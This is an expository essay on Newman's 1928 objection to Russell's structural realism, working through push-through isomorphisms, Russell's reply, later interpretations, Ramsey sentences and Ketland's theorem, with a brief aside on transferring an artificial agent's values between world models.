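# Newman's objection and triviality arguments against purely structural correspondence

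## What a structure is, and why one can be put on any set of the right size

People often say that a wiring diagram has the same structure as a circuit, or that a scientific theory has the same structure as the part of the world it describes. Newman's objection is that such a statement can give almost no information. The British mathematician Max Newman published it in 1928 against the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who had held that science gives us knowledge of only the structure of the physical world. Newman replied that any collection of things has any structure you like, as long as it has the right number of members and nobody specifies which relation among them is meant. Philosophers have since used arguments of the same form against accounts of what the content of a theory is, what words refer to, and what it takes for a physical object to run a program. A similar argument has come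 up in the interpretation of neural networks.

The objection may also bear on artificial agents. An agent's world model represents the states its environment can be in, how those states change and what the agent would observe in them. Its utility function assigns each state a number for how much the agent values it. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) asks what should happen to those numbers when an agent replaces one model with another, and proposes transferring them by matching the structure of the two models. Whether such a match means anything depends on some elementary mathematics.

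### Relations, extensions and isomorphisms

Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, explained "same structure" with a group of people and the relation of being acquainted. If we draw a dot for each person and join two dots with a line whenever the two people know each other, the drawing has the same structure as the group, even though dots are nothing like people and lines are nothing like acquaintance.

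The extension of a relation between two objects is the set of ordered pairs of which the relation is true. *Introduction to Mathematical Philosophy* (Russell 1919) gives the example of "father", whose extension is the set of all pairs (x, y) such that x is the father of y, and adds that nothing else about the relation matters for mathematical purposes. Two relations with different meanings can therefore have the same extension. If the people in a village who know each other are exactly those who share a well, then "knows" and "shares a well with" are true of the same pairs. The extension of a relation among three or more objects is a set of longer ordered lists.

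A bijection pairs off the members of two sets, leaving none out and using none twice. An isomorphism is a bijection under which a relation holds among objects exactly when the matching relation holds among their partners. In Newman's example, each person is paired with a dot, and two people know each other exactly when a line joins their dots. A structure is a set of objects with relations on them, considered only up to isomorphism, which means that we ignore differences between isomorphic copies. Russell said less formally that two relations have the same structure "when the same map will do for both".

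Russell's map had five points, a to e, and seven arrows: from a to b, c and d, from b to c, from c to e, and from d to c and e. Replacing the points with any five other things while keeping the arrows leaves the structure unchanged. Adding an arrow from a to e changes the structure even though the points are the same, so the objects alone don't determine the structure. Newman went further and held that a bare collection has no structure, so it makes no sense to ask about the structure of four dots without specifying a relation among them.

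An automorphism is an isomorphism of a structure with itself. The map that leaves every object in place is always an automorphism. An automorphism that moves at least one object is a symmetry.

### The push-through construction

We can copy a structure on a set D onto any other set D′ with the same number of members. Button and Walsh (2015), in *Structure and Categoricity*, call this the push-through construction and count it among the simplest observations in model theory, the branch of logic that studies which formal sentences are true in which structures.

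Let R be a relation on D, and let f be a bijection from D to D′. Define a relation R′ on D′ as follows:

R′ = the set of all pairs (f(x), f(y)) for which (x, y) is in R.

We need to show that R holds between x and y exactly when R′ holds between f(x) and f(y). If R holds between x and y, then (f(x), f(y)) is in R′ by definition. Conversely, suppose that (f(x), f(y)) is in R′. Then, by the definition of R′, some pair (u, v) in R has f(u) = f(x) and f(v) = f(y). Since f is one-to-one, u is x and v is y, so R holds between x and y. Therefore f is an isomorphism.

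If the structure has several relations, we copy them all using the same f. For a relation with three or more places, we take each list of objects it relates and replace every object with its partner. If the structure singles out a particular object, we single out its partner in the copy. Newman called the structure W, and the proof is the same length however many relations W has.

The proof assumes that every set of ordered pairs is the extension of some relation. This looks harmless for a finite set, because one can list the pairs, but infinite sets require further assumptions. In *The Concept of Structure in The Analysis of Matter*, Demopoulos and Friedman (1989) point out that the result for current physical theories requires strong axioms of set theory, and that in the 1920s it was unclear whether such axioms belonged to logic or to mathematics. Some replies to Newman reject the assumption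 even for finite sets, arguing that an arbitrary list of pairs is not a real relation.

### Four people in a ring

In a small example from Newman's paper, there are four people, A, B, C and D. A and B know each other, as do B and C, C and D, and D and A, but A and C are strangers, and so are B and D. If we draw the four as dots on a circle in alphabetical order, each person knows only their two neighbours. The extension of "knows" here has eight ordered pairs, since each of the four acquainted pairs counts in both directions.

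Suppose a kitchen drawer holds a key, a cork, a spoon and a candle. We can pair A with the key, B with the cork, C with the spoon and D with the candle. The construction then gives us a relation that holds, in both directions, between key and cork, cork and spoon, spoon and candle, and candle and key. Under this relation the contents of the drawer form a ring, just as the four people do, but this tells us only that the drawer holds four things.

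A different pairing may give a different ring. There are 4! = 24 ways to pair the people with the objects, but they yield only three distinct relations. It is easiest to see this on the people themselves, by asking which rings four people could form:

| Order round the ring | Who knows whom | Strangers |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | AB, BC, CD, DA | AC, BD |
| A, B, D, C | AB, BD, DC, CA | AD, BC |
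| A, C, B, D | AC, CB, BD, DA | AB, CD |

This is because the ring has eight automorphisms. A can go to any of the four positions, and B must then go to one of the two neighbouring positions. That determines where C and D go, so there are 4 × 2 = 8 possibilities. Four are rotations (including the one that moves nobody) and four are reflections. Two bijections produce the same relation exactly when they differ by an automorphism, so the 24 bijections fall into sets of eight, giving 24/8 = 3 relations. The same division works for any finite structure with n elements: the number of distinct copies of it on n given objects is n! divided by the number of its automorphisms. This is a case of the orbit-stabilizer theorem, which Weinstein (2016) applies to graphs in his logic notes.

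Three is a small share of what is available. Four objects make 16 ordered pairs (counting pairs of an object with itself), and a relation may include or leave out each one, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 binary relations on any four objects. Counting isomorphic relations as the same structure leaves 3,044 structures, according to *Number of binary relations on n unlabeled points* in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. The drawer has all 3,044 at once, each under a different relation.

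In pure mathematics, it is not a problem that a structure can be put on any set of the right size. The natural numbers can be built out of sets in John von Neumann's way, where each number is the set of all smaller numbers, or in Ernst Zermelo's, where each number after zero is the set whose only member is the number before it. Both give the same arithmetic. Button and Walsh trace the philosophical point to Paul Benacerraf, who argued in 1965 that arithmetic is only about how the numbers relate to one another in their progression. We can always put the right order on a large enough collection, so arithmetic requires only that there be enough objects. The problem arises when someone uses the same kind of statement to report a fact about the world.

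### Claims that are easy to confuse

The statement "some relation on these four people forms a ring" is true of any four people, as it would be of any four objects, so someone who makes it has told us only how many people there are. The same goes for "some relation on this set has structure W", whatever W is, provided the set is the right size.

By contrast, "Acquaintance forms a ring among these four people" can be false. A relation on four people has 65,536 possible extensions, and only three of them make the sentence true. Even if we assume that acquaintance is mutual and that nobody counts as their own acquaintance, only three of the remaining 64 patterns are rings. To find out whether the four people form a ring, you would have to ask them who knows whom.

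Both statements mention the same structure. They differ in the word "acquaintance", which picks out a relation without describing its structure. Newman concluded that statements about structure are worth making only when they concern the structure set up by a definite, given relation, and he objected that Russell had left himself no means of specifying the relation. Saying which objects we are talking about doesn't solve the problem either. As Demopoulos and Friedman stress, Newman's problem arises after the objects have been specified, because those objects, too, stand in every relation that a list of pairs can define.

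People sometimes confuse either statement with the claim that there is exactly one isomorphism between two structures. Here the relations on both sides are given, and the question is how many ways there are to match the objects. Suppose a second group of four people also form a ring of acquaintances. There are then eight isomorphisms between the groups, one for each automorphism of the ring. Given one isomorphism, we can get all the others by rotating or reflecting the first group before applying it. We can't tell from who knows whom which member of the second group corresponds to A, since all four occupy the same kind of position.

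Russell's five-point map has no symmetries. Only a has three outgoing arrows, only d has two, and only e has none. The other two points, b and c, each have one outgoing arrow, but c has three incoming arrows and b has one. Any copy of the map therefore matches the original in exactly one way. Adding detail can often remove symmetries. If we mark A in the ring as a special person, two of the eight automorphisms remain, the one that moves nobody and the one that swaps B and D. If we instead record who is taller than whom, and all four differ in height, only the one that moves nobody remains.

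This extra detail does not answer Newman. We can use any of the 24 bijections to copy the ring and the order of heights together onto the contents of the kitchen drawer, and since the combined structure has no symmetries, the 24 copies are distinct. Each copy matches the four people in exactly one way, yet the claim that the drawer has this structure under some pair of relations is as empty as before. A claim can also be informative when the matching isn't unique. It is a real discovery that the second group of people forms a ring of acquaintances, even though eight matchings fit it equally well.

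### Sets of different sizes

An isomorphism requires a bijection, so two structures with different numbers of objects are never isomorphic. For infinite sets, "the same number" means that a bijection exists, which is why there are as many even numbers as whole numbers. If the second set is larger, we can still copy the structure onto a part of it that has the right size and leave the other objects unrelated to anything. So every set with enough members satisfies the weaker claim that some of its members have structure W under some relation.

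If the second set is smaller, some objects must share a counterpart or have none, so we need a looser standard than isomorphism. In practice we may need one for larger sets too. De Blanc's example is an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and then learns that there are five. He looks for a correspondence as close to an isomorphism as possible and allows it to be probabilistic, so that a position in the new model can correspond partly to one old position and partly to another. He still specifies the relations, though, and judges closeness by where each movement takes the agent and what the agent would see there.

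## Russell's account of physical knowledge and Newman's 1928 objection

In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Russell tried to explain how what we see and hear can be evidence for physics, even though physics describes a world very unlike the one we perceive. A table looks brown and solid, for example, but according to physics it is a swarm of electric charges. Russell answered that perception can tell us how the physical world is arranged but not what it is like in itself.

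Newman helped a little with the book he later criticised. Russell gave some of its chapters as lectures at Trinity College, Cambridge, in autumn 1926. According to Grattan-Guinness (2012), in *Logic, Topology and Physics*, Newman attended them and helped Russell prepare two chapters for publication, on constructing points and the order of space-time from events. Newman read his criticism to the Cambridge Moral Science Club in December 1927, and the journal *Mind* published it the following April.

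### From percepts to their causes

The basic items in Russell's theory are events. Some are percepts, such as a patch of colour someone sees or a note someone hears, and Russell located these in the perceiver's head. He used "phenomenalism" for the view that percepts are the only events. *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy* (Landini 2018) quotes him as objecting that phenomenalists rely on testimony, which requires something in one person to cause something in another. Newman doubted that anyone could really believe phenomenalism. Nobody saw the solar system form, so a phenomenalist has to say that the clues from which the astronomer James Jeans reconstructed the process are there only to delude him.

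Russell's main evidence for unperceived events was that when several people look at the same thing, their percepts differ but fit together by the laws of perspective. We can arrange the percepts around a centre, which is where common sense puts the object. Russell assumed that this group of percepts has further members, unperceived events in the places where nobody is standing, arranged around the same centre by the same laws. Newman compared this to a large white screen on which a red pattern appears wherever someone treats a small patch. If the treated patches all look like parts of concentric circles, it is reasonable to infer that the circles run across the whole screen. In *The Analysis of Matter*, Russell identifies the physical object with the whole group of events. He allowed that there may be some substance at the centre, but thought it irrelevant to science because the events around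 it would produce the same percepts without it.

Russell inferred what the unperceived events are like using the principle that different effects have different causes. If you see red and green side by side, the stimulus to the red percept differs in some way from the stimulus to the green one. Landini describes the relation between causes and percepts as many-one, meaning that several events may cause the same percept but no event causes two different ones. We can therefore infer that causes differ when percepts differ, but not that causes are the same when percepts are the same. Many separate events on the sun produce a single percept even through a powerful telescope, and two objects that look alike to the naked eye may look different under a microscope. The causes must have all the structure the percepts have, and they may have more.

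When someone hears a scale of eight notes, the percepts form a series from lowest to highest. Russell inferred that the stimuli form a series too, "in respect of some character which corresponds causally with pitch", though we can't know what this character is in itself. In *Human Knowledge* (1948), he argued that because the sun looks round, we can infer that it is round in physical space, but we can't make the same inference about its brightness, since brightness isn't a structural property.

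In some passages Russell held that we don't know the relations between physical things either. Votsis, in *The Upward Path to Structural Realism*, cites Russell's statement that the spatial relations in physics are not those we perceive in the visual field, but correspond to them in a way that preserves their logical properties. On this view, in Newman's comparison, we know about unperceived events only what a blind man could be told about a picture.

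Newman saw much to like in this theory. It lets us say something about things nobody could ever perceive, and it gives a clear meaning to questions a sceptic might dismiss, such as whether matter consists of atoms. The London Underground is a system of passages, halls and tubes, best described by a plan of each station and a map that shows every station as a single dot. One could say that the Underground "consists of atoms", namely the stations. Whether matter consists of atoms is likewise a question about structure alone, and Newman thought the evidence showed that matter does consist of atoms.

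### The objection

Newman's quarrel was with the claim that we know *nothing but* structure. Russell had written that structure is all we can validly infer from perceptions, and he had recommended "complete agnosticism" about everything in the physical world except its mathematical properties. Newman argued that our knowledge of the external world would then have to take this form:

There is a relation R such that the external world has structure W with reference to R.

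Physicists can specify the structure W in as much detail as they like, but all we know about the relation R is that it exists. By the push-through construction, any collection with the right number of members has structure W under some relation. So if the formula expresses all that we know, we have learned from physics only how many events there are, and Newman held that we could know even this only "theoretically".

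In the example of the eight notes, "some relation arranges the stimuli in a series" is true of any eight events. We can list them in 8! = 40,320 different orders, and each order gives a relation that arranges them in a series. Russell might answer that he meant the relation that corresponds causally with pitch. Newman considered a similar answer for the world as a whole. He took R to be what Russell called causal continuity, so that events close together on a map of the structure are causally continuous with each other. If we know what causal continuity is, we know something about the external world besides its structure, which Russell had denied. If we don't, "causally continuous" is just a name for whatever relation gives the world structure W, and the formula is as empty as before.

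### Real relations and important relations

Newman saw only one way to resist this argument, which was to deny that there is always a relation with the required structure. Russell would first have had to give up or restrict his own definition, according to which a relation is the class of all pairs (or longer lists) that satisfy some formula. The formula can be a bare list. Take four objects called a, α, β and γ, and consider:

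x is a, and y is α or β or γ.

This relation holds between a and each of the other three objects, so it arranges the four in a star with a in the middle. A defender of Russell could call such a relation fictitious, since its only property is that it holds between the things it does hold between. The defender could then say that the structure of the world comes from a real relation, and that there may not be a real relation for every structure. Newman accepted that "fictitious" has a clear sense here.

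Newman replied that real relations, in this sense, are also too easy to find. Suppose we know that the world has structure W under a real relation. To specify W, we need a map whose points we can tell apart and name, and we can then give each event the name of its counterpart on the map. If there were only four events, named a, α, β and γ, the relation "denoted by letters of different alphabets" would arrange them in a star. Someone who knew the names could work out which events this relation holds between, so it is more than a bare list of pairs. (Strictly, it holds in both directions, while the listed relation runs only from a outwards, but "x has a Latin name and y has a Greek one" fixes that.) Newman said that a similar device would work for any number of events and any structure. The claim that some *real* relation gives the world structure W is therefore also uninformative, because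 it would be equally true of any other structure that the same number of events could have.

The argument still works if the map fits the events in more than one way, as it would if W were the ring of four acquaintances, because Newman needs only one fitting to provide the names. A better complaint is that the events stand in this relation only because we named them, and that a real relation shouldn't depend on what we call things. But this complaint adds a condition to the definition of "real", and Newman expected that there would always be another unwanted relation to exclude. He concluded that the defender would have to say that R is an *important* relation and that the others are trivial.

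Russell had used the word "important" for a different purpose in his first chapter. If we take a point to be a series of real numbers, its coordinates, then the theorems of geometry are true of numbers. This interpretation is legitimate, but Russell called the application to physical space the important one. Newman replied that Russell had a criterion for importance here, because only one interpretation involves our percepts. With unperceived events, the objects are already fixed and we have to choose between relations. We know only which events each relation holds between, and the pattern is the same for all of them, so we have no basis for comparing their importance. Importance would have to be one of "the prime unanalysable qualities of the constituents of the world", which Newman thought absurd.

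He didn't argue the point further. Treating importance as a basic feature of unperceived events is odd, since things are normally important to someone or for some purpose. The idea seems less odd if we replace "important" with a word that doesn't refer to anyone's interests, and in the same year Carnap was willing to take the notion of a "founded" relation as basic.

Newman also explained what such a classification would have to achieve. Let C be the class of relations to which R is supposed to belong. We must be able to apply the classification to relations between unperceived events, and logic alone must not guarantee that C contains a relation for every structure. Even then, C might happen to contain one for every structure, and "some relation in C gives the world structure W" would again be true whatever W was. So we would also need evidence that C lacks a relation for some structures.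 Newman thought our experience of familiar collections suggested the opposite. People are related in many ordinary ways, such as being older, living nearby or owing money, and in a group of four we could probably find a relation for almost any pattern.

For larger groups his expectation is doubtful. Ten objects have 2¹⁰⁰ possible binary relations, which is more than 10³⁰. Even if we count isomorphic relations as the same structure, more than 10²³ structures remain, because each has at most 10! = 3,628,800 copies on the ten objects. A single relation sets up only one structure on a given set, so if C contains a few thousand relations, or even a few billion, almost all structures on ten objects must be absent. A good reason to think that C is small would therefore be enough to meet Newman's demand, but it is hard to say what puts a relation in C when we know only where the relations hold.

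### Newman's remedy and what it costs

Newman concluded that we must know at least one relation between unperceived events directly if we are to know anything about them besides their existence. He suggested that we understand what it means for two such events to be "causally adjoined", meaning that they are near each other in time and space, or overlap, "or do something of the sort", and he called this relation causal proximity. Russell's doctrine would then be that we know the qualities of percepts, but know only the structure that causal proximity sets up among all other events. This claim can be false, just as it can be false that acquaintance links four people in a ring.

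Newman thought that Russell might have meant this all along, especially in the last part of the book, but he warned that the amended theory loses much of the original's appeal. Russell could no longer claim to have avoided the difficulties of talking about something unknowable. We learn what proximity is from percepts that are close to each other, and it isn't obvious that we can derive from them a concept general enough to use in a theory of how atoms are made up. Phenomenalists don't have this problem, since they speak only of other people's percepts, and we are acquainted with things of that kind. And if we know one non-structural fact about the external world directly, an idealist can ask why we shouldn't know others. Newman said that the amended theory needed a good deal of further argument to show that it was true.

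### Russell's letter

Russell replied privately on 24 April 1928. He wrote that he had read the article "with great interest and some dismay", that it made his statements that we know only structure "either false or trivial", and that he was "somewhat ashamed at not having noticed the point for myself". He agreed that to say the physical world is susceptible to a certain structure is only to say something about its cardinal number, or how many members it has. Grattan-Guinness prints this letter, another from Russell and two from Newman.

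He added that he had never really meant that we know nothing but structure. He had always assumed that percepts and unperceived events are continuous in space and time, an assumption "so axiomatic in my thoughts" that he failed to notice he had appeared to deny it. In particular, he had assumed that percepts and unperceived events might be co-punctual. Five events are co-punctual when there is a region common to all of them. A larger group is co-punctual when every five of its members are, and Russell defined a point as a co-punctual group to which no further event could be added. He had also assumed that one could get from one end of the universe to the other in a finite number of steps between overlapping events. He said that co-punctuality can hold among percepts and that we can perceive it.

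This is close to Newman's remedy, with co-punctuality in place of causal proximity. "Co-punctuality has structure W among events" is informative because it rules out most of the ways events might overlap. Russell said he had not had time to work out how far co-punctuality would protect him or make his metaphysics less plausible. Newman liked the idea enough to suggest in September that Russell take co-punctuality as an undefined primitive.

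Russell never published a reply. In 1944 he said he was surprised that anyone considered the causal theory of perception open to question, and Grattan-Guinness takes this as a sign that he had forgotten the exchange. Yet in *Human Knowledge* he stated Newman's requirement himself, without naming Newman. He wrote that the relation which orders space-time must be "defined in terms derived from experience", because otherwise the statement that space-time has a certain geometry has no substantial empirical content. He proposed contiguity or compresence, the relation between two things that someone experiences together.

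### The missing "not"

One remark in the letter has led to a different account of what Russell thought he was conceding. After agreeing that a statement about structure is only a statement about cardinal number, Russell added in brackets that this is "not quite so trivial" as it seems if the number is finite, which he thought not improbable. Landini argues that Russell must have meant *not* finite.

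According to Landini, Russell took Newman to be saying that the number of events fixes their structure. Landini's argument depends on well-orderings, which arrange things in a line so that every non-empty selection of them has a first member. Any two well-orderings of five objects have the same structure, but well-orderings of infinitely many objects can differ in structure. For example, we can put the whole numbers in the usual order 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, or we can move 0 to the far end, after all the others. Only the second ordering has a last member. Russell's construction of points assumed that events can be well-ordered, and he noted that a countable infinity of events is enough to generate a continuous space-time. The number of events would fix the structure of a well-ordering if there were finitely many of them, but not if there were infinitely many, so on this reading Russell's theory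 already avoided the problem.

The letter itself offers little support. Landini reports that Russell went over the typed original by hand, correcting a misspelling twice and adding a pair of brackets, but there is no sign of a missing "not". The sentence also makes sense as it stands, because discovering that the world contains only finitely many events would be remarkable.

Even if Landini is right about what Russell meant, Newman's objection still applies to infinite collections. Newman argued that a collection has every structure of the right size at once, under different relations, not that the number of objects determines their structure. For example, one relation puts the whole numbers in the usual order, and another puts 0 after all the others. If we know only that one of these relations exists, we know nothing about the numbers except how many there are.

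### Can a perceived relation reach what nobody perceives?

Landini also holds that Russell had a sufficient answer in what he calls the assumption of correlation, which is that unperceived events cause percepts in the many-one way described above. In Landini's view, Russell could count this as empirical knowledge without claiming to know the nature of the events or the relations between them.

The assumption is more than a claim about number, because it connects the events with percepts we know. But we can't learn from it how the events are related to one another. In the example of the eight notes, each with its own stimulus, we can define a relation R that holds between stimuli x and y exactly when x causes a higher note than y. The stimuli form a series under R because the notes are ordered and each has its own cause. This would be true even if the stimuli had nothing in common apart from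 causing those notes. R also leaves out every event that causes no percept. If all we can say about the stimuli is that some relation among them matches pitch, the correlation between stimuli and notes already guarantees that, and we learn nothing more about the stimuli.

Pashby (2015), in *Understanding Russell's Response to Newman*, starts by noting that Russell seemed untroubled by the objection. If Russell thought it was fatal, it is strange that he neither changed his theory nor dealt with the problem in print. Pashby explains this by arguing that Newman had only pointed out an ambiguity, which Russell could already resolve because he held that we perceive some relations. Pashby takes these relations in intension, distinguishing them by what they are, so "knows" and "shares a well with" differ even if they are true of the same pairs. He argues that this avoids triviality without claiming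 more knowledge of external relations than Russell had claimed in the book.

Elkind and Shipley, in *Why Russell Was Not an Epistemic Structural Realist*, distinguish inferring the structure of a relation we already know from inferring that some unknown relation exists and has a given structure. Newman's objection applies only to the second inference, and they believe Russell relied on known relations. He had counted several relations as perceptible, including before and after within a single moment of experience, and spatial relations within the visual field. Elkind and Shipley quote the philosopher Christopher Pincock, who proposes replacing "some relation R has certain formal properties and holds among external things" with "C has those properties and holds among external things", where C is a definite relation that we know from experience. Pincock regards this as an amendment to Russell's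 theory, but Elkind and Shipley think it was already part of the theory.

Whether Russell escapes Newman's objection depends on whether the relation we perceive between percepts also holds between events nobody perceives. If those events stand only in a counterpart relation, we know nothing about that relation except its structure. Russell's statement that the spatial relations of physics are not identical with perceived ones counts against Elkind and Shipley. They suggest he meant only that the particular instances differ, as two cases of one thing being above another are different instances of the same relation. They also point out that he identified the time of physics with the time we experience. But Landini quotes Russell's reason, which was that we infer both kinds of time from other data and so know only their mathematical properties. The identification therefore gives us no perceived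 relation that could also hold between unperceived events. Russell's letter to Newman favours Elkind and Shipley, since it describes co-punctuality as perceptible and as capable of holding between percepts and non-percepts. The book is ambiguous, as they admit, and Newman's reading of it was reasonable.

### Is "trivial" the right word?

Votsis (2003), in *Is Structure Not Enough?*, defends the view that structure is the most we can hope to know. He concedes that "there exists a relation with this structure" is uninformative. But he thinks structural realists, who hold views like Russell's, claim more than this. They claim that we have identified a particular structure by observation, and that one of its many concrete instances is the physical system we are studying. He thinks it doesn't matter that we could also have used set theory to define the structure without observing anything.

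He compares this to counting. We can add 133 and 123 by arithmetic and get 256. We can also take a collection of 133 objects and another of 123 and count them all. The answer is the same, but that doesn't make the count worthless, because we learn something about the objects from it. Likewise, set theory supplies every structure of a given size, while observation shows which of them relations between observable things actually have.

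This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that structural knowledge of observable things is worthless, but Newman never said that. The problem arises when we move from observable things to unobservable ones. The claim that two piles together contain 256 objects could have been false, since there might have been 255, whereas the claim that some relation among certain unobserved things has structure W must be true if there are enough of them. Careful observation may have led us to W, but that doesn't make the second claim any more informative. Votsis's fuller claim, that one instance of the structure *is* the system under study, could well be informative, but only if something fixes which relations in the system we mean.

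Votsis doubts that anything can uniquely pick out the world's relations. He appeals to the American philosopher W. V. Quine, who argued that we can say what a theory refers to only by translating it into a background theory, whose own reference needs a further background theory, and so on. Observation and structure can rule out some unintended interpretations, but not all. Votsis concludes that realists must accept this, and he challenges critics to show how we could pick out the relations uniquely. If he is right, Newman's remedy is also out of reach, but it doesn't follow that the formula has more content than Newman thought.

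Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, traces the dispute to two ways of understanding knowledge of the world's structure. On the first, we replace every non-logical term in a theory with "something", so that the theory claims only that some relations are arranged in a particular way. Newman attacked this version, and Lutz agrees that it amounts to a claim about cardinality. On the second, we know which structure the world has, up to isomorphism. Lutz regards this knowledge as far from trivial, because we would know how the relations between objects are arranged, though not which object is which.

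Suppose we learn that the four people form a ring under the relation that actually holds among them, but not who occupies which place. This excludes most of the patterns they might have formed, and we can learn it without knowing that the relation is acquaintance. But one relation must count as theirs, out of all those that a list of pairs can define. Russell can adopt Lutz's more generous understanding of structural knowledge only if the physical world's relations are already distinguished from all the other sets of pairs.

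## Ramsey sentences and what observation adds

Unlike Newman's formula, scientific theories contain words for things we can observe. A theory of electrons has consequences about clicks and pointer readings, and we know what a click is before we learn any physics. Modern structural realists therefore let a theory's observational words keep their ordinary meanings and treat only the other words as placeholders in a structure. They hope that we can still learn more from such a theory about unobserved things than how many there are.

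Their reasons differ from Russell's. *Newman's Objection and the No Miracles Argument* (Smithson 2017) traces their position to two opposing arguments. According to the no-miracles argument, a theory's success in predicting new phenomena would be a miracle if the theory weren't at least approximately true. According to the pessimistic induction, many successful theories of the past turned out to be false, so we have no reason to be more confident about our own. John Worrall proposed a compromise in 1989. Augustin Fresnel had explained light in terms of an ether, which physicists no longer believe in, but his equations for light passing from one medium to another survived in James Clerk Maxwell's electromagnetic theory. Worrall concluded that Fresnel was wrong about the nature of light but right about its structure.

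### Forming a Ramsey sentence

Worrall and two other philosophers of science, Grover Maxwell and Elie Zahar, identify what we can know from a theory with its Ramsey sentence. The name comes from Frank Ramsey, who described the idea in 1929. Suppose that a theory has finitely many axioms, so that we can join them into a single sentence. We sort its non-logical words into observational ones, O, and theoretical ones, T, and write the theory as Θ(O, T). Then we replace each theoretical word with a variable, using the same variable wherever the word occurs, and put "there are properties and relations such that" in front:

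Θ(O, T) becomes ∃X Θ(O, X).

O, T and X each stand for a list. The variables in X range over properties and relations, not objects, and on the usual understanding any set of objects or of ordered pairs can be a value.

Jeffrey Ketland gives an example in *Empirical Adequacy and Ramsification, II*. The physicist Max Born was the grandfather of the singer Olivia Newton-John. If we replace "grandfather" with a variable, we get "there is a relation that Max Born bears to Olivia Newton-John", which would be true even if the two had been strangers.

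A theory entails its Ramsey sentence. The two have the same consequences among sentences without theoretical words, so we lose nothing testable by replacing the theory with its Ramsey sentence. The Ramsey sentence is still partly about unobservable objects, because we form it by removing only the words for their properties and relations.

Smithson borrows an example from Grover Maxwell, the theory that whenever a radium atom decays, a suitably placed Geiger counter clicks. The Ramsey sentence is that there are two properties such that, if anything has both, there is a click. This is true even in a world with no clicks, since we can choose properties that nothing has. To see what a Ramsey sentence can rule out, we need a theory that requires some unobserved things to exist.

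### Three counters

Suppose there are three counters, a, b and c. Counters a and b click, and c stays silent. According to a small theory, an electron hits each clicking counter, and no electron hits more than one counter. We turn "electron" into the variable E and "hits" into the variable H, and keep "counter" and "clicks" as they are:

There are a property E and a relation H such that, for each clicking counter, some unobserved thing has E and bears H to that counter, and nothing with E bears H to more than one counter.

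Any two unobserved things, u and v, are enough to make this sentence true. We can let E be the property that only u and v have, and let H hold only between u and a and between v and b, so that each clicking counter has its own partner. Since a and b need different partners, the sentence is true, given the two clicks, exactly when there are at least two unobserved things. These could be specks of dust in another galaxy that never come near a counter. If there are ten unobserved things, we can choose partners for a and b in 10 × 9 = 90 ways.

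According to a rival theory, a single electron hits every counter that clicks. The two theories can't both be right about electrons, but both Ramsey sentences are true if there are at least two unobserved things.

Now take a theory on which an electron hits every counter, and every counter that an electron hits clicks. It follows that c clicks, which is false. Its Ramsey sentence also implies that c clicks, so that sentence is false however many unobserved things there are.

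### The collapse argument

Demopoulos and Friedman argued that the result in the electron example holds for every theory. If a theory is consistent, it has a model, which is a set of objects with relations that make all its axioms true. Suppose the theory's observational consequences are true and the world contains the right number of things. We can then use the push-through construction to copy the model's theoretical relations onto the world, and the copies make the Ramsey sentence true. So anyone who knows that the observational consequences are true, and that there are enough things, can deduce the Ramsey sentence by set theory alone. Demopoulos and Friedman concluded that, on this account, all theories with the same observational consequences would be equally true.

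This was especially awkward for Russell, who had rejected phenomenalism, the view that statements about the physical world follow from statements about perception. If logic and the number of events are enough to establish every statement about unperceived events, then, given that number, those statements follow from any premises, including statements about perception. Demopoulos and Friedman pointed out that Russell's theory would then guarantee the phenomenalist thesis.

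### A gap in the argument

Ketland, in *Empirical Adequacy and Ramsification* (2004), agreed with most of this but found a technical mistake. The truth of all a theory's observational consequences doesn't guarantee the truth of its Ramsey sentence. His original counterexample used a formal theory of truth. In *Does the Truth of a Ramsey Sentence Reduce to its Observational Consequences?* (2013), he gave a simpler one, which he learned from the logician Johan van Benthem.

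In one example, the observable things are the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and we can observe which number comes after which. The theory includes every truth about them that we can state in first-order logic, which lets us speak of all or some numbers but not of all or some sets of numbers. It also has a theoretical property F such that 0 has F, whenever a number has F the next one does too, and some number lacks F.

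These conditions look contradictory, but they have a model. In that model there are extra objects that come after all the ordinary numbers, so that nobody could reach them by counting up from 0, and the extra objects lack F. The theory is therefore consistent. It already includes every first-order truth about the numbers, so it can't have a false consequence about them without contradicting itself. Yet its Ramsey sentence is false. Among the actual numbers, any property that 0 has, and that each number passes on to the next, belongs to all of them, so none is left to lack it. (A Ramsey sentence requires finitely many axioms, which this theory doesn't have, but Ketland notes that an additional predicate solves the problem.)

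Demopoulos and Friedman needed a model that matches the observable facts, but they had only shown that there is one that makes the same first-order sentences true. If there are finitely many observable things and finitely many observational words, the two requirements are equivalent, because one first-order sentence can describe a finite structure completely. The requirements could therefore differ for a real scientific theory only if the observable world is infinite.

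### Ketland's theorem

Ketland repaired the argument by using a language with two sorts of variable. One sort ranges over observable objects such as chairs, bar magnets and voltmeter pointers, and the other over unobservable ones such as particles and points of space-time. Observational relations hold only among observable objects, theoretical relations only among unobservable ones, and mixed relations connect the two. In the example of the counters, "clicks" is observational, "electron" is theoretical and "hits" is mixed. Ketland's Ramsey sentence replaces the theoretical and mixed words with variables.

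A model is empirically correct if its observable part is isomorphic to the actual observable objects with their actual observational relations. Ketland proved the following theorem:

The Ramsey sentence of Θ is true if and only if Θ has a full model that is empirically correct and has as many objects in its theoretical domain as there are unobservable objects in the world.

In a full model, property variables range over all sets of objects, and relation variables range over all sets of ordered pairs (or longer lists), except that each sort of variable is restricted to its own kind of relation.

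One direction of the proof is short. If the Ramsey sentence is true, some relations on the actual objects satisfy Θ, and the objects with those relations form the required model.

For the other direction, suppose that we have a model M of the kind described. Since M is empirically correct, there is an isomorphism φ from its observable objects to the actual ones. Since its theoretical domain has the right size, there is a bijection ψ from its theoretical objects to the actual unobservable ones. We copy the theoretical relations in M along ψ by the push-through construction. For a mixed relation R between observable and theoretical objects, we define

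R* = the set of all pairs (φ(x), ψ(y)) for which (x, y) is in R.

The map φ already carries the observational relations in M onto the real ones, so we don't need to construct any. Together, φ and ψ make the actual objects, with the new relations, isomorphic to M. The axioms of Θ are true in M, so they are also true of the actual objects under the new relations, which is all the Ramsey sentence requires.

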